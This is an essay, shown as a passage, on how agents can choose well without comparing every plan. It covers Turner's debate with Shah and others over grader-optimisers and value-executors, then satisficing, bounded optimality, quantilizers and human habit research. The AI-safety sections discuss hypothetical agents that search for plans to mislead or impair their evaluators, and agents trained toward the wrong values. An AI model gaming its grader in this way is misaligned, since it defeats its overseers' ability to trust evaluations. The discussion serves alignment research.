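The example also assumes conditions that make the curse strong. Suppose instead that there are two equally good plans, and that each estimate is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high three-quarters of the time, and the winner is overestimated by 0.5 on average. If both estimates rest on the same mistaken assumption, so that they are always too high or too low together, the average overestimate is zero. Real differences between the plans also reduce the overestimate,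 although by less than the 2006 paper reported. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected the average disappointment for three plans worth −1, 0 and 1 from 0.22 to 0.54.

Choosing an overestimated plan can disappoint an agent without harming it. If every plan is worth 0, for example, the agent loses nothing by choosing the one it has overestimated most. An agent that knows about the curse can also correct for it. Smith and Winkler recommended a Bayesian adjustment, which moves each estimate towards what the agent expected beforehand, and moves less reliable estimates further. Suppose that plans of a certain kind have an average value of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. An estimate of 4 whose error has a standard deviation of 1 then shrinks to 3.2, while an estimate of 6 whose error has a standard deviation of 3 shrinks to about 1.8, so the agent should choose the plan with the lower original estimate.

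This adjustment removes the curse if the agent has the right probability distributions. Ben-Haim asks where the agent is supposed to get them. Turner quotes a related warning that a search over a very wide range of plans would tend to find any flaws in these distributions.

### Plans that mislead the evaluator

Normally distributed errors are never very large in practice. Even the best-looking of ten billion plans is overestimated by only about six and a half standard deviations, far too little to produce a rating of ten million on a scale where eight or nine is usual. Ratings like that become possible when the content of a plan can affect the evaluator. Turner imagines a panel of people with enhanced abilities who spend 5,000 years working out how many diamonds a plan would produce. One possible plan is a long sequence of commands that would impair their minds as they studied it and make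 them write down an enormous number.

Suppose that one plan in a billion would be disastrous but scores 1,000, and that the scores of all other plans have ordinary errors. An agent that compares three random plans has a three-in-a-billion chance of encountering such a plan. If it compares a million, the chance is about one in a thousand. If it compares ten billion, it will almost certainly encounter one and choose it, because no ordinary plan scores anywhere near 1,000. Considering one more option can therefore do harm when considering it damages the judgement needed to turn it down. People usually assume that it can't, which is sensible for everyday plans.

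A grader-optimiser is in even more danger, because it searches for plans deliberately rather than picking them at random. Evaluation-child studies his mother's judgement and constructs a plan to exploit it, so it hardly helps that such plans are rare.

An agent could maximise some graders' scores over all possible plans and still do just what its designer intended. One critic gave the example of a grader that gives 1 to the plan of sitting on a chair and chewing gum in an exactly specified way, and 0 to every other plan. Turner accepted the example and narrowed his claim to cases in which people want an agent to find good plans that they could not have specified themselves. These are also the cases in which a planning agent is most useful.

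### Deciding what to think about

Turner answers that an agent can also choose which plans to examine, and can predict the results of examining them. Suppose an agent that values diamonds has an hour to think. It could look for ways to improve its method of making diamonds, or it could simulate in detail a superintelligence that is trying to persuade it to adopt a certain plan. If it ran the simulation, it would be convinced that the plan was superb. But it can use its world model to predict, before running the simulation, that it would be fooled and end up with few diamonds. It therefore gives examining the plan a low rating, even though it would give the plan itself an enormous rating after examining it, and works on its manufacturing method instead. A grader-optimiser that made the same prediction would have a reason to run the simulation.

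People do something similar when they stay out of a shop because they know the salesman will talk them into a purchase they'll regret. They don't need to hear the pitch to know they should avoid it.

This protection depends on the agent recognising a misleading line of thought from a rough description, without following it to the end. It can avoid a persuader it knows about, but not a mistake in its world model that it has no reason to suspect. Turner accepts that a value-executor will sometimes choose a bad plan because of an ordinary error, and that an adversary who controlled its observations could deceive it.

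Turner also describes a danger from the agent's own values, which in humans we would call motivated reasoning. A value for luxury might make the agent think of buying a gold laptop, and then of how the purchase would stimulate the economy and so help people, so that its value for altruism also favours the purchase. Turner expects a sufficiently intelligent agent to overcome this problem through some kind of bargaining among its values, but he does not show how.

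### Turner's planning program

Turner also sketched a planning agent in pseudocode, an outline of a computer program that leaves out the details. It works roughly as follows:

1. Start with the plan of doing nothing. Predict its consequences, and let the diamond value score them by how many diamonds they contain.
2. Get five possible changes to the current plan from the world model.
3. Apply one of the changes, predict the consequences and score them.
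4. If the score is higher than the current plan's, adopt the changed plan and look for further changes.
5. Carry out the plan, which may include running a different kind of search.

The third step of the pseudocode predicts the consequences of the old plan, but Turner clearly meant it to predict those of the changed plan. As written, the new score would always equal the old one, so the agent would reject every change and never do anything. With the step corrected, the agent might start from 0 predicted diamonds, adopt a plan to search a riverbed because that raises the prediction to 3, and then add a geologist to the plan because that raises it to 8.

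The corrected program still compares scores and keeps the higher one. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah called it "a bog-standard consequentialist", meaning an ordinary agent that judges plans by their consequences. He asked why it did not count as a grader-optimiser whose grader was the diamond value.

Accepting improvements one at a time doesn't remove the optimiser's curse either. Suppose again that all plans are worth 0 and the errors are independent. An agent that goes through 1,000 plans one after another, always keeping the one with the best score so far, will overestimate its final choice by about 3.2 standard deviations, the same as if it had compared all 1,000 at once. Any protection must come from examining relatively few plans and from drawing them from a source that seldom suggests misleading ones.

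Turner gave two answers to Shah. The first was that a grader-optimiser would score plans on a different quantity. The diamond value in his program scores a plan by how many diamonds the world model predicts it will lead to. A grader-optimiser would score the plan by the number it predicts the diamond evaluator will output. If a plan would sabotage the evaluator so that it reports a million diamonds when there are none, Turner's program would score the plan at 0, while the grader-optimiser would score it at a million.

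The second answer was that the two agents would also think of different plans. An animal-welfare activist and a businessman have different histories, which bring different plans to mind, so they aren't just ranking the same list differently. Similarly, an agent that reward had shaped to obtain high outputs from an evaluator would have learned to consider studying how the evaluator works, an idea much less likely to occur to an agent shaped to obtain diamonds.

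Shah agreed that the details differed but doubted that they changed the conclusion. Both agents choose plans according to the output of some predictive model. An evaluator that considered how a plan would affect it might give low scores to plans for deceiving it, and the grader-optimiser would then do well. And if the original agent's world model mistook cubic zirconia for diamond, that agent would fill warehouses with fakes. Shah thought the outcome depended on how well each system detects misleading plans, and that Turner had given no reason to expect the world model to be much better at this than a good evaluator.

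### What if the agent has the wrong values?

Shah objected more broadly that Turner had compared a flawed grader with a value that was already right. Someone has to instil the value, and if they instil the wrong one, the agent would use all its intelligence to pursue it. Instead of value-child, the mother might get a boy who values challenges that require hard work. He would enrol in harder and harder courses, and his grades would keep falling. A trainer might mistake a picture of a diamond for a real one and reward the agent for making it. Or the trainer might reward thoughts about pretty, transparent rocks, and find much later that the agent was covering the universe in clear quartz.

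Shah added that a realistic agent considers only two or three plans, but that this does not help by itself. Those plans are not random, so we still need to know how the agent came up with them. The same question applies to any method that picks at random from the better-rated plans, such as quantilizers, which the next section describes.

Turner replied that values need not be perfect. One person who is fanatical about diamonds might prefer pink stones and another white, but he expected that both would make diamonds if they became superintelligent, whereas an AI aiming at evaluations of diamonds would not. This example, like the value for candy that survives the loss of a rule, shows that values can tolerate some changes. But Shah's examples concern a value for the wrong object, such as quartz instead of diamonds, which is more than a slight imperfection.

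Charles Foster, an AI researcher who had commented on Turner's drafts, defended the distinction by separating how the finished agent should think from how to produce an agent that thinks that way. Training can go wrong for either design. If it succeeds, the value-executor bases its decisions on what will produce diamonds, and it will use its own intelligence to avoid mistakes about them. The grader-optimiser bases its decisions on what will earn high evaluations, so Foster concluded that it needs a grader that can withstand anything it tries, as well as the successful training that both designs need.

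Shah tested this with a hypothetical agent that values diamonds and discovers a more efficient manufacturing process that leaves some impurities. Because it runs a vast number of factories, even a 0.001% gain is worth a great deal, so it begins to wonder how impure a diamond can be. In effect, its search for efficiency leads it to cases where its own concept of a diamond is least reliable. Foster expected such an agent to notice the danger because it cares about diamonds. It might look for savings that didn't raise this question, or commit itself to a minimum purity before changing anything. Shah agreed that the agent would try to avoid errors by its own standards, but it would have no reason to protect its trainers' standards where they differed from its own.

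During the exchange, Foster gave up his claim that a grader-optimiser would reject its own design on reflection because the design works against the agent's own interests. Shah answered that an agent that wants only high evaluations, for their own sake, does not regard a misleading plan as a mistake, because the plan gets it exactly what it wants. The conflict is only between the agent and the people who hoped that high evaluations would lead to diamonds.

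Shah also rejected Foster's count of problems. He thought that instilling the right values and building a robust grader are both hard because it is hard to judge an AI system's plans accurately, so solving that problem might fix both. He asked Foster to name a technique that would instil the right values but could not also make a grader robust, or a failure that only a grader-optimiser could suffer.

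Foster replied that the deeper problem was to understand why a system makes its decisions. If researchers could read its reasons, they could use this ability during training to give it the right values. With a grader-optimiser, they would have to keep checking its reasons for as long as it ran, because it would always deceive the grader if it could. I think this is the best argument for value-executors in the exchange, though it assumes that the values stay fixed after training. Shah saw an advantage in grader-optimisers, because people often don't know exactly what they want and a grader can be told to favour plans that help them find out. By the end, Foster agreed that value-executors were not obviously better, but he still thought them more promising on balance.

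### A conflict off-stage, and an ideal evaluator

Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, made a similar point to Shah's. Suppose he wants diamonds and programs an AI to want them too, but the AI understands "diamond" differently. It may then find what it considers a brilliant way to make diamonds, while he sees it exploiting a loophole. With a grader, the same mismatch arises between his concept and the grader's. The value-executor looks free of conflict only because Turner's account leaves out the programmer, which moves the conflict "off-stage".

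Byrnes also suspected that Turner was really objecting to simple, unchanging graders that face an enormous range of plans. A grader made of a billion patterns, each with its own grade, could probably lose a few and still work, just as a person can lose a few rules about candy.

After the two men talked, Turner attributed much of the disagreement to his own unclear writing. He specified that an agent is a grader-optimiser only if the grader's output is the main or only thing it optimises. This clarifies the definition but does not remove the mismatch between programmer and AI. Turner answered a similar objection from someone else by saying that a child who likes mocha is not searching for ways to differ from a parent who likes latte. He is right, and this child does differ from evaluation-child, who gains by finding his mother's errors. An AI that values quartz likewise gains nothing from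 disappointing its trainers, but it will still disappoint them.

Vivek Hebbar proposed an alternative that keeps a utility function. The agent is loyal to an ideal utility function that it cannot calculate, and its internal evaluator tries to approximate that function. Suppose the evaluator has to score the plan "search as widely as possible and carry out whatever scores highest on this evaluator". It can predict that a wide search would find plans that score well because of its own flaws, so it gives the wide search a low score. For the same reason, the agent would willingly replace its evaluator with one that came closer to the ideal.

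Turner replied that, at least in people, no ideal function is needed, because contextual values can explain why someone distrusts and improves his own judgement. Another participant asked how a person could approximate an ideal that he has never heard of and cannot specify. A more modest suggestion was that an agent judges plans one way in advance and another way after seeing how they turned out. If a friend persuades someone to try coffee and he finds it disgusting, he doesn't need an ideal utility function to learn that his advance judgement was wrong. But his later judgement can also be mistaken, and it comes too late if the plan was irreversible.

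### What survives

Turner's argument combines what the agent scores with how widely it searches, but a designer could choose these separately. The table shows the main danger of each combination.

| | A few plans suggested by experience | Every possible plan |
|---|---|---|
| **Scores the predicted number of diamonds** | Ordinary mistakes, and suggestions that leave out better plans | The plan about which the world model is most wrong |
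| **Scores the predicted output of an evaluator** | Plans for influencing the evaluator, if the agent thinks of them | The plan that misleads the evaluator most |

The difference between the rows holds despite the objections. An agent that scores predicted diamonds will reject a plan it knows would fool its evaluator, while an agent that scores the evaluator's output will accept it. The difference between the columns also holds, but only if whatever suggests the plans is reasonably reliable. An agent that values the wrong thing could still do harm in any row or column.

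However, the rows do not separate value-executors from agents that maximise expected utility. A utility function scores outcomes, so an explicit maximiser whose function counts existing diamonds belongs in the top row with value-child. It too will refuse to sabotage its own evaluator to get a high reading. Only the limited search does not fit the picture of an agent that compares all possible plans. Hebbar's proposal shows that even a limited search is compatible with pursuing a utility function, because an agent can expect a narrower search to lead to better outcomes.

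Turner's program shows what such a search could look like, but it does not specify how many suggestions are enough, when a plan is good enough to carry out, or what to do when no small change improves a poor plan.

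## What theories describe good decisions made without comparing every option?

Economists, philosophers and computer scientists worked on the gaps in Turner's program decades before he wrote it. Herbert Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), proposed a rule for when an option is good enough. He knew of no evidence that people facing complex choices perform the calculations that standard economic theory requires, and he wanted an account of rational choice suited to an organism with limited knowledge and computing power.

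### Accepting the first option that is good enough

An agent following Simon's rule, known as satisficing, sets an aspiration level, the lowest result it would find satisfactory. It then examines options one at a time and takes the first that reaches that level. Simon gives the example of a person selling a house who regards $15,000 as acceptable. She would prefer $25,000 to $16,000, but Simon notes that offers often arrive one after another, and she may have to accept or refuse each before she sees the next.

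The aspiration level rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are scarce. An agent that finds nothing satisfactory can also look for new kinds of option, and Simon expected persistent agents to do this more and lower their standards less.

Simon also worked out the best acceptance price for each day, which equals the amount the seller can expect to get if she refuses that day's offer and acts optimally afterwards. To calculate it, she needs almost complete knowledge of the probabilities of future offers. A seller who lacks this knowledge can start with a high acceptance price, watch the offers and adjust the price, without calculating any probabilities.

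To see how much she might lose, suppose she gets one offer on each of five days, each equally likely to be any amount from $10,000 to $20,000, and has to take the last offer if she has rejected the others. The optimal minimum prices to accept on the first four days are then $17,417, $16,953, $16,250 and $15,000, in that order.

| Seller's rule for the first four days | Average sale price |
|---|---|
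| Use the optimal acceptance prices | $17,751 |
| Start at $18,000 and come down by $1,000 a day | $17,732 |
| Accept anything above $15,000 | $17,344 |
| Start at $25,000 and come down by $1,000 a day | $15,000 |

The seller who starts at $18,000 loses only $19 on average by not calculating, but her rule works this well because she started in the right range. The seller who starts at $25,000 refuses every offer until she has to accept one.

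When there are many options, looking for a good enough one can take far less searching than looking for the best. Simon estimated that 16 moves in the middle of a chess game, eight by each player, allow about 10^24 legal sequences. In two positions he tried, a player who looked for a clearly winning position rather than the best one could choose a move after examining fewer than 100 sequences.

Satisficing also works for an agent with several values and no common scale for them. Someone choosing a job may care about salary, climate, prestige and how pleasant the work is. She can set a minimum for each and take the first job that meets them all, without deciding how much salary a better climate is worth. But she may take a job that is worse in every respect than the next one she would have looked at. An agent with many contextual values could use the same kind of rule, rejecting any plan that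 falls below the minimum for any one value.

### Plans that keep other options out of consideration

Satisficing gives an agent a rule for when to stop looking, but not for which options to consider. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, argued that the plans an agent has already adopted can do much to narrow those options. Once a woman has decided to attend a meeting, she can ignore options that would keep her from it and think about how to get there. Her plans can also be partial. She may decide to buy a book on the way home and leave the choice of credit card as a small, well-defined problem to solve later.

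Bratman and his co-authors sketched a design in which a filter discards options incompatible with the agent's plans, and the agent weighs only the rest. The filter has to take much less computation than the deliberation it replaces. Since the agent made its plans without knowing everything that would happen, the design also includes an override, a set of conditions under which the agent considers an incompatible option anyway.

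Their example is a robot called Rosie, which goes to replace the tube in a faulty computer display but finds that someone has turned the contrast down. Turning it back up is incompatible with the plan to replace the tube, but it is so much cheaper that the override should make Rosie reconsider. If the old tube instead turned out to be repairable, repair might be slightly better than replacement, but working this out could take longer than the improvement is worth.

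No setting of the override works in every such case. An ideal agent would reconsider only when this would lead to a worthwhile change of plan. As Bratman and colleagues point out, such an agent might as well skip the deliberation and switch to the new option whenever it was inclined to reconsider. In practice, a designer has to accept some wasted deliberation and some missed opportunities. The agent might later adjust the override's sensitivity, lowering it after too much fruitless deliberation and raising it after too many missed opportunities.

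Value-child's wish to work hard acted rather like an override. He was already standing with his friends when a prediction about his maths class made him reconsider. *Rational decision-making in resource-bounded agents* defends a related theory, in which agents choose actions by choosing plans that prescribe them. It uses expected values to evaluate plans, but denies that a realistic agent can aim to find the optimal plan.

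### Judging the program instead of the decision

These rules are cheap to follow, but we also need a standard for how well a limited agent is doing. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), reject the standard of eventually finding the right answer, because a chess program that meets it may take 10^50 times too long to move. They propose bounded optimality, which applies to the program that runs on a given machine and not to each decision. If V(l, M, E) is the expected utility of running program l on machine M in environment E, the bounded-optimal program is

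l* = argmax V(l, M, E),

where argmax means the l that gives the highest value, and l ranges over all programs that the machine can run.

Suppose letters reach a sorting machine every two seconds. One program reads only the postcode, takes one second and is right 90% of the time. Another reads the whole address, takes three seconds and is right 99% of the time. The second program has time to read only two-thirds of the letters, so it sorts about 66% of the post correctly, which makes the first program better for this machine. If the machine ran the programs twice as fast, the second could read every letter and would be the better choice.

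A bounded-optimal agent can therefore make individual decisions that look foolish, such as sending a letter to the wrong town when the full address was plainly written on it. The definition also doesn't specify how the program works internally. It might calculate expected utilities for a few options, follow fixed rules, or combine the two.

A related approach counts thinking as a cost. The statistician I. J. Good described one version in 1971, which Russell and Subramanian quote as maximising expected utility "taking into account deliberation costs". In 2020 the psychologists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths set out a method for studying human thought on this basis, called resource-rational analysis. The researcher lists the heuristics that a mind could run and looks for the one with the highest

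net value = expected utility of the resulting choice − expected cost of the thinking.

The researcher then checks whether people behave as this heuristic predicts.

For example, suppose the quality of flats in a city follows a normal distribution, a viewing reveals a flat's quality exactly, and each viewing is as bad for the flat-hunter as losing a tenth of a standard deviation in quality. The best of six flats is on average 1.27 standard deviations above the mean, which leaves 0.67 after subtracting 0.6 for the viewings. The best of a hundred is on average 2.51 above the mean, but she would have to subtract 10 for the viewings. If she has to decide in advance how many flats to see, she should see six.

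### When a simple rule beats a careful calculation

In these examples, the agent accepts a worse choice to save time or effort. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, argue that a simple rule can also be more accurate than a complex one, even if information and computation are free. The reason lies in a standard formula for the average squared error of a method that learns from a limited sample:

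total error = bias² + variance + noise.

Bias is the difference between the truth and a method's average prediction over all possible samples. Variance measures how much its predictions change from one sample to another. Noise is the part of the error that no method can remove. A flexible method can have no bias and still predict badly, because it fits chance patterns in its sample.

Suppose a simple rule has a bias of 2 and a variance of 1, while a flexible method has no bias and a variance of 9. Excluding noise, the expected squared error is the squared bias plus the variance, so the simple rule is more accurate, with an error of 5 compared with 9. Four times as much data typically reduces variance to about a quarter. The flexible method then has the smaller error, at about 2.25 compared with 4.25.

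Gigerenzer and Brighton describe tests of two simple rules for judging which of two things scores higher on some measure, such as which of two cities has more people. Tallying counts the clues in favour of each and gives every clue the same weight. Take-the-best checks the clues one at a time, starting with the one that has been most reliable on its own, and decides by the first that distinguishes the two. For example, if only one city has a top-division football team, the rule may choose that city without checking any more clues. The researchers tested both rules against multiple regression, a statistical method that calculates the best-fitting weights, across 20 studies. Regression fitted the known cases best, but both simple rules were more accurate on average for new cases. Take-the-best used an average of 2.4 clues, while the other two methods used 7.7.

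Simple rules aren't better everywhere, despite these averages. Early research found that tallying did well when the outcome was hard to predict, there were no more than ten cases for each clue, and the clues were correlated. Take-the-best ignores how the clues depend on one another. In an artificial environment with uncorrelated clues, it predicted worse than a version that accounts for these dependencies.

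*Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2009) used seven sets of monthly returns to compare 14 models for choosing an investment portfolio with the rule of dividing the money equally among the available assets. In the main tests, each model made its estimates from the previous 120 months, chose a portfolio for the next month, and repeated this each month. One measure of success was the Sharpe ratio, the average return above that of a riskless asset divided by the standard deviation of those excess returns. None of the models consistently beat the equal split on this or the other measures.

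Estimation errors made the classic optimising method perform poorly. For a set of US industry sectors, its monthly Sharpe ratio was 0.38 when it could use the whole record in hindsight, twice the equal split's 0.19, but fell to 0.08 when it had to rely on past data. In an example from *1/N*, a draft that DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal circulated in 2006, two nearly identical assets both have a true expected return of 8%, so the best portfolio is half of each. If the investor mistakenly estimates the first at 9%, the method puts 635% of her wealth into it, funded by selling borrowed holdings of the second. With figures typical of the US stock market, the method would need about 3,000 months of data to beat the equal split for 25 assets, and about 6,000 months, or 500 years, for 50.

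Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark*, repeated the study with data up to 2023. Again, no strategy performed best in every case. But the original strategies had a significantly higher Sharpe ratio than the equal split in 19 of 72 comparisons, up from 5. They thought this was probably because markets had become more volatile. Using more data also helped, as the formula predicts. For one set of industry portfolios, the classic method had a Sharpe ratio of 0.06 when it used only the latest ten years of data, and 0.39 when it used all the earlier data as well. The equal split had a ratio of 0.22.

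The investment results are evidence against optimising with poorly estimated inputs, not against expected utility as a standard. An investor who maximised expected utility and properly accounted for her uncertainty might also choose the equal split. However, several of the 14 models were designed to allow for estimation error, and they did not consistently beat the equal split either.

### Sampling from the better options

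A search can also go wrong because the utility function leaves something out. An AI system told to make money on the stock market might cause a crash if its utility function didn't count crashes as bad. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2015) introduced Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, which is meant to limit such damage. A base distribution γ gives each action a probability, perhaps the probability that a person would take it. The quantilizer ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top-ranked ones whose probabilities add up to q, and picks one of them at random, in proportion to γ.

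If T is the set of actions it keeps, their probabilities under γ add up to q. The quantilizer therefore chooses an action a in T with probability γ(a)/q, and never chooses an action outside T. In either case its probability Q(a) is at most γ(a)/q. Now let c(a) be any cost that is never negative, whether or not the designer thought of it. Then

Σ Q(a) × c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ γ(a) × c(a).

The left side is the expected cost of using the quantilizer, and the sum on the right is the expected cost of acting on the base distribution. With q = 0.1, the quantilizer's expected cost is at most ten times that of imitating people.

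Suppose that one in 10,000 of the trades a person might make would cause a crash, and that these trades also have the highest expected profits. A maximiser always chooses one of them. A quantilizer has a one in 1,000 chance of choosing one if q = 0.1, and a one in 100 chance if q = 0.01. A smaller q raises expected profits but also makes a crash more likely.

The same reasoning gives some support to Turner's limited search. If each suggestion has an expected harm of 5, then the best-looking of ten has an expected harm of at most 50, because the chosen plan can't do more harm than all ten together. This limit is reassuring only if the suggestions come from a fairly safe source and the agent doesn't ask for too many.

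The quantilizer's guarantee depends on the base distribution in the same way. *When to use quantilization* defends the necessary assumption by arguing that a teacher may forget some possible failures when specifying a goal, but is unlikely to leave out mistakes she often makes herself. Risk also accumulates over repeated decisions. If a quantilizer has a one-in-1,000 risk of causing a crash on each trade, the chance of at least one crash in 1,000 independent trades is 63%, compared with about 10% for someone trading from the base distribution. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions and gives an efficient algorithm, assuming that the costs at different steps are independent.

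A quantilizer is only a partial alternative to maximising, because it still ranks its options by expected utility. Unlike a maximiser, it doesn't have to choose the top option, and it relies on the base distribution to reflect which actions are normal. This can also give it an advantage over a satisficer, which might build a maximiser as a good enough way to reach its goal. MIRI notes that a quantilizer is less likely to do this if people would very rarely do it.

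### Does the maximising only move up a level?

Each of these theories leaves something to choose, whether an aspiration level, the sensitivity of an override, a program or the fraction q. A defender of maximising can object that the best choice is the one with the highest expected utility, so the agent still has to maximise, only one level up.

If the agent had to make that choice by calculation, the objection would hold and the agent would save no effort. Calculating Simon's optimal acceptance price requires far more information than making the sale. Russell and Subramanian observe that finding the best way to deliberate is often harder than solving the original problem. The agent would also need a method for choosing among ways to deliberate, then a method for choosing that method, and so on. An explicit maximiser faces the same regress when it tries to calculate which plans are worth considering.

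But an agent can use a heuristic without having chosen it. Gigerenzer and Brighton describe how an ant judges the size of a possible nest. It runs around inside for a fixed time while laying a scent trail, leaves, then returns and takes a different path. The more often it meets the old trail, the smaller the nest. In one experiment, ants met the trail 1.96 times as often in nests of half the area, very close to the factor of two that an exact measure would give. Ants use this method because it was favoured by natural selection, not because they compared it with others.

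Learning can select a heuristic in a similar way within one lifetime. Suppose Rosie sometimes reconsiders after a small surprise and sometimes only after a large one, and reward strengthens whatever computations came before a quick repair. Rosie may come to reconsider about as often as is worthwhile, without ever considering how sensitive to be. The regress stops because learning changes the agent without deliberating.

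Even if this reply is right, we may still be able to describe the selection as optimisation. Reinforcement learning tends to raise expected reward, biologists often model evolution as if it maximised reproductive success, and bounded optimality is defined by a maximum. Someone who claims only that good heuristics come from something like optimisation can therefore accept every theory in this section. The reply refutes the stronger claim that the agent must do the maximising when it decides.

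Selection does not guarantee a good heuristic either. It can only favour the better of the rules that happened to arise, under the conditions at the time. If the seller who learned to accept $15,000 moves to a city where similar houses sell for $150,000, she may accept the first offer she gets, but she can raise her aspiration level after hearing what her neighbours were paid. If ants' nests changed shape, the ants' rule could adapt only through evolution, unless they could learn too.

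## How do people choose without comparing every plan?

Like the house seller who moved to a more expensive city, people can keep following a learned rule after conditions have changed. A professor who has used the same entrance for years may walk up to it even though he knows builders have closed it. When he notices his mistake, he heads for another door. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) use this example to ask how habits and goals together guide action. In most modern accounts, familiar surroundings trigger a habit directly. Habits still respond to circumstances, though. Drummond and Niv (2020) point out that someone who walks home out of habit still turns left at the correct junction.

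### Stored values and predicted consequences

Psychologists often model habit and planning as two kinds of reinforcement learning. Model-free learning stores a value for each action and adjusts it after each reward. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* (2016) gives a full version of the rule, which in its simplest form is

new value = old value + α × (reward − old value),

where α, the learning rate, is between 0 and 1. Model-based planning instead uses the world model to predict where each action will lead and how good that would be. A diner who hears that her favourite restaurant has lost its chef can plan to eat elsewhere at once, whereas her stored value for going there will fall only after a bad meal.

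In *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) designed a task in which the two methods lead to different choices. Seventeen people each completed 201 trials. On each trial, they first chose between two symbols, labelled A and B here. Choosing A led to a pink pair of symbols 70% of the time and to a blue pair otherwise, while B did the reverse. They then picked a symbol from that pair and either won money or didn't. The chances of winning changed slowly, so they had to keep learning.

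Suppose all the values start at 0.5 and α is 0.2. Someone chooses A, happens to get the blue pair, and wins 1. A model-free learner raises the stored value of A to 0.6 and tends to choose it again. A planner raises the value of the blue pair to 0.6. She calculates 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53 for A and 0.57 for B, so she tends to switch to B, which usually leads to the blue pair.

| Result of the last trial | Tendency with stored values | Tendency with planning |
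|---|---|---|
| Usual pair, win | Repeat first choice | Repeat first choice |
| Usual pair, no win | Switch | Switch |
| Unusual pair, win | Repeat first choice | Switch |
| Unusual pair, no win | Switch | Repeat first choice |

The participants' choices showed both patterns. In a model that combined the two methods, the median weight was 61% for stored values and 39% for planning, though people varied a good deal. In brain scans, activity in the ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain, reflected both stored and planned values, although researchers had associated the region with model-free learning alone. It reflected planned values more in people who planned more. Daw and colleagues concluded that the two methods are probably more integrated than in the usual account of two separate systems.

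The 61% depends on the task. Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2018), in *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems*, report that among 197 participants in this task, those who planned more did not reliably win more. In a redesigned version with 184 participants, people planned more, and planning correlated with winnings at 0.55. When the experimenters multiplied the rewards by five on some trials, people planned more on those trials in the new version but not in the old one. Held, Lesage and colleagues (2025), in *When models matter*, also argue that the balance between the two methods depends on the demands of the environment.

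Kool and colleagues suggest that people learn and store a value for each way of deciding, based on the rewards and effort it has involved before. A person could then come to plan in certain situations out of habit, without explicitly calculating whether planning is worth the effort. Such a calculation would bring back the regress of deciding how to decide.

These results are evidence against the idea that people work out every choice from its predicted consequences. They do not show that people manage without scores, because both methods in the model give each option a number and favour the higher one, and a stored value is itself an estimate of future reward. Some critics dispute even the first conclusion. Dezfouli and Balleine argued that the apparent signs of model-free learning come from a planner that selects whole sequences of actions and then carries them out without further thought.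 *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* (Morris and Cushman, 2019) separated the two explanations in two experiments and found evidence for both processes.

Stored values and planning can also contribute to the same estimate:

value of a plan ≈ predicted rewards of its first few steps + stored value of the situation they lead to.

A chess player does something like this when she calculates three moves ahead and judges the resulting position by feel. *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum* (Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues, 2016) tested the idea by adding a third step to the task. People planned as far as the second step but relied on stored values for the third. Under time pressure, they relied on stored values for the second step too.

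### Abandoning a line of thought after a loss

People limit a search by looking only a few steps ahead, and they also cut off particular branches. In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012) asked 46 volunteers to move among six states on a screen by pressing one of two buttons. The volunteers had to make two to eight moves in a row, each with a known gain or loss. Eight moves allow 256 sequences. The largest gain was always 140, while the largest loss was 70, 100 or 140, depending on the group.

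In the group that faced losses of 140, one of the best routes always avoided them, so a person could ignore everything beyond a large loss without earning less. In the other two groups this shortcut cost people money, because the best route sometimes ran through a large loss to a larger gain. Yet the tendency to take it was no weaker in those groups. For 40 of the 46 volunteers, the estimated probability of abandoning a line of thought was higher after a large loss than after other outcomes. Ordinary dislike of losses could not account for this, because the volunteers' choices still showed pruning after the researchers allowed for their treating a loss as about 1.4 times as important as a gain of the same size.

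Despite pruning, volunteers in the group with the smallest losses accepted an immediate loss of 70 to reach the gain that followed when they had three moves to plan. They tended to miss the same route when it came later in a five-move plan.

Huys and colleagues inferred this from people's choices, because nobody can directly observe a person abandoning a line of thought. Their best model matched 91% of the choices, compared with 77% for one that searched every sequence. If they are right, an imagined loss triggers a reflex that acts on thinking rather than on movement, much as Turner's contextual values act on a planner. The drawback of such an influence is that a good plan with an unpleasant step may never be evaluated.

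### Habits that choose goals

Fiery Cushman and Adam Morris proposed, in *Habitual control of goal selection in humans* (2015), that people can use stored values to select a goal and then plan how to reach it. Kool and colleagues give the example of a journalist who covers different events each day. Obtaining interviews was a useful goal yesterday and will be useful today, so he can adopt it out of habit. But he has to plan how to get each interview, because reaching the president takes different steps from reaching a political dissident.

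To test this, Cushman and Morris modified the two-step task. Participants chose between two actions drawn from a set of four. Actions 1 and 3 usually led to a blue state, and the others usually led to a red one. Occasionally an action led to a green state instead, and this was equally likely whichever action the person had chosen. Suppose someone chooses action 1, presumably to reach blue, but lands on green and wins money. There are three ways she might respond:

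- A pure planner would not change her first choice, because no action is more likely than another to lead to green.
- A habit attached to actions would make her more likely to choose action 1 again, but would not affect action 3.
- A habit attached to goals would make her more likely to choose action 3 as well, because she was aiming for blue when the reward came.

Across several experiments, people responded in the third way, becoming more inclined to aim for blue after being rewarded for missing it. We would expect this if reward crudely strengthens whatever was active in the mind shortly before, as shard theory assumes, and if that can include a goal. Calculating expected reward would not lead people to respond this way.

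In *Reward Reinforcement Creates Enduring Facilitation of Goal-directed Behavior*, Ballard, Waskom and colleagues (2024) had 86 people judge moving coloured shapes by colour, shape or direction of motion, with a symbol on each trial showing which rule to use. Correct answers earned a reward 85% of the time under one rule and 15% of the time under the others. In a later phase without rewards, people were still slightly faster and more accurate with the favoured rule. The gain in accuracy was about equivalent to going from 75% to 77.5%. The researchers found no sign that people had become worse at switching to the other rules. Reward seems to have made one goal easier to pursue without making it hard to drop, so "habit" may be too strong a word for the result.

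People also tend to stay with a goal once they have it. *Building momentum* (2025) compares models of persistence, all of which give the probability of keeping the current goal as

P(keep) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s + βA)).

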